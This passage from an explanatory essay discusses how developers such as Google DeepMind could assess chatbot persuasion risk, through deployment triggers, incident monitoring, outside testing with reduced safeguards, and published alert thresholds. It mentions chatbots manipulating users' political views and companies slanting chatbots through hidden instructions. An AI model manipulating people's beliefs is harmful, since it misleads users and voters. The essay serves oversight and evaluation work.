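A developer could reassess a chatbot when its deployment changes, such as when the number of users passes a set limit, when the chatbot starts remembering earlier conversations, or when a customer wants to use it to contact voters. Google DeepMind already considers the scale of a release, but only when judging the risk that remains after a model has reached a capability level. For persuasion, it would make sense to consider scale first. Basing assessments on deployment works poorly for downloadable models, because their developers can't count the users or see what they do.

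Monitoring incidents provides evidence about real use, including methods that no one thought to test. But the evidence comes late, and persuasion is harder to notice than a cyberattack that locks a company's files, because people who change their minds about a policy seldom suspect manipulation. Companies are also unlikely to report that they have slanted their own chatbots. Regular checks of the hidden instructions they give those chatbots would be more likely to catch this than waiting for complaints.

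Outside researchers can check a developer's results if they get suitable access. For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. This tested whether the model produces harmful content, not whether people believe it. METR's sample framework goes further by giving independent evaluators a version of the model with few safeguards, so they can see what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

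Google DeepMind has also released the materials for its human experiments. The announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), presents them as a toolkit for measuring manipulation in the real world, but warns that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior outside it. To relate the two, researchers would need data that only AI companies have, such as how often users bring up politics and how many return to the subject. Companies could provide these figures as totals, without handing over anyone's conversations.

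Assessing persuasion risk will still require some judgment, because no experiment can settle how bad it is to mislead a voter or how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version of the framework, criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. The company could address part of that criticism by publishing its alert threshold before it tests a model. Outsiders could then see if it later raised the threshold and ask why.
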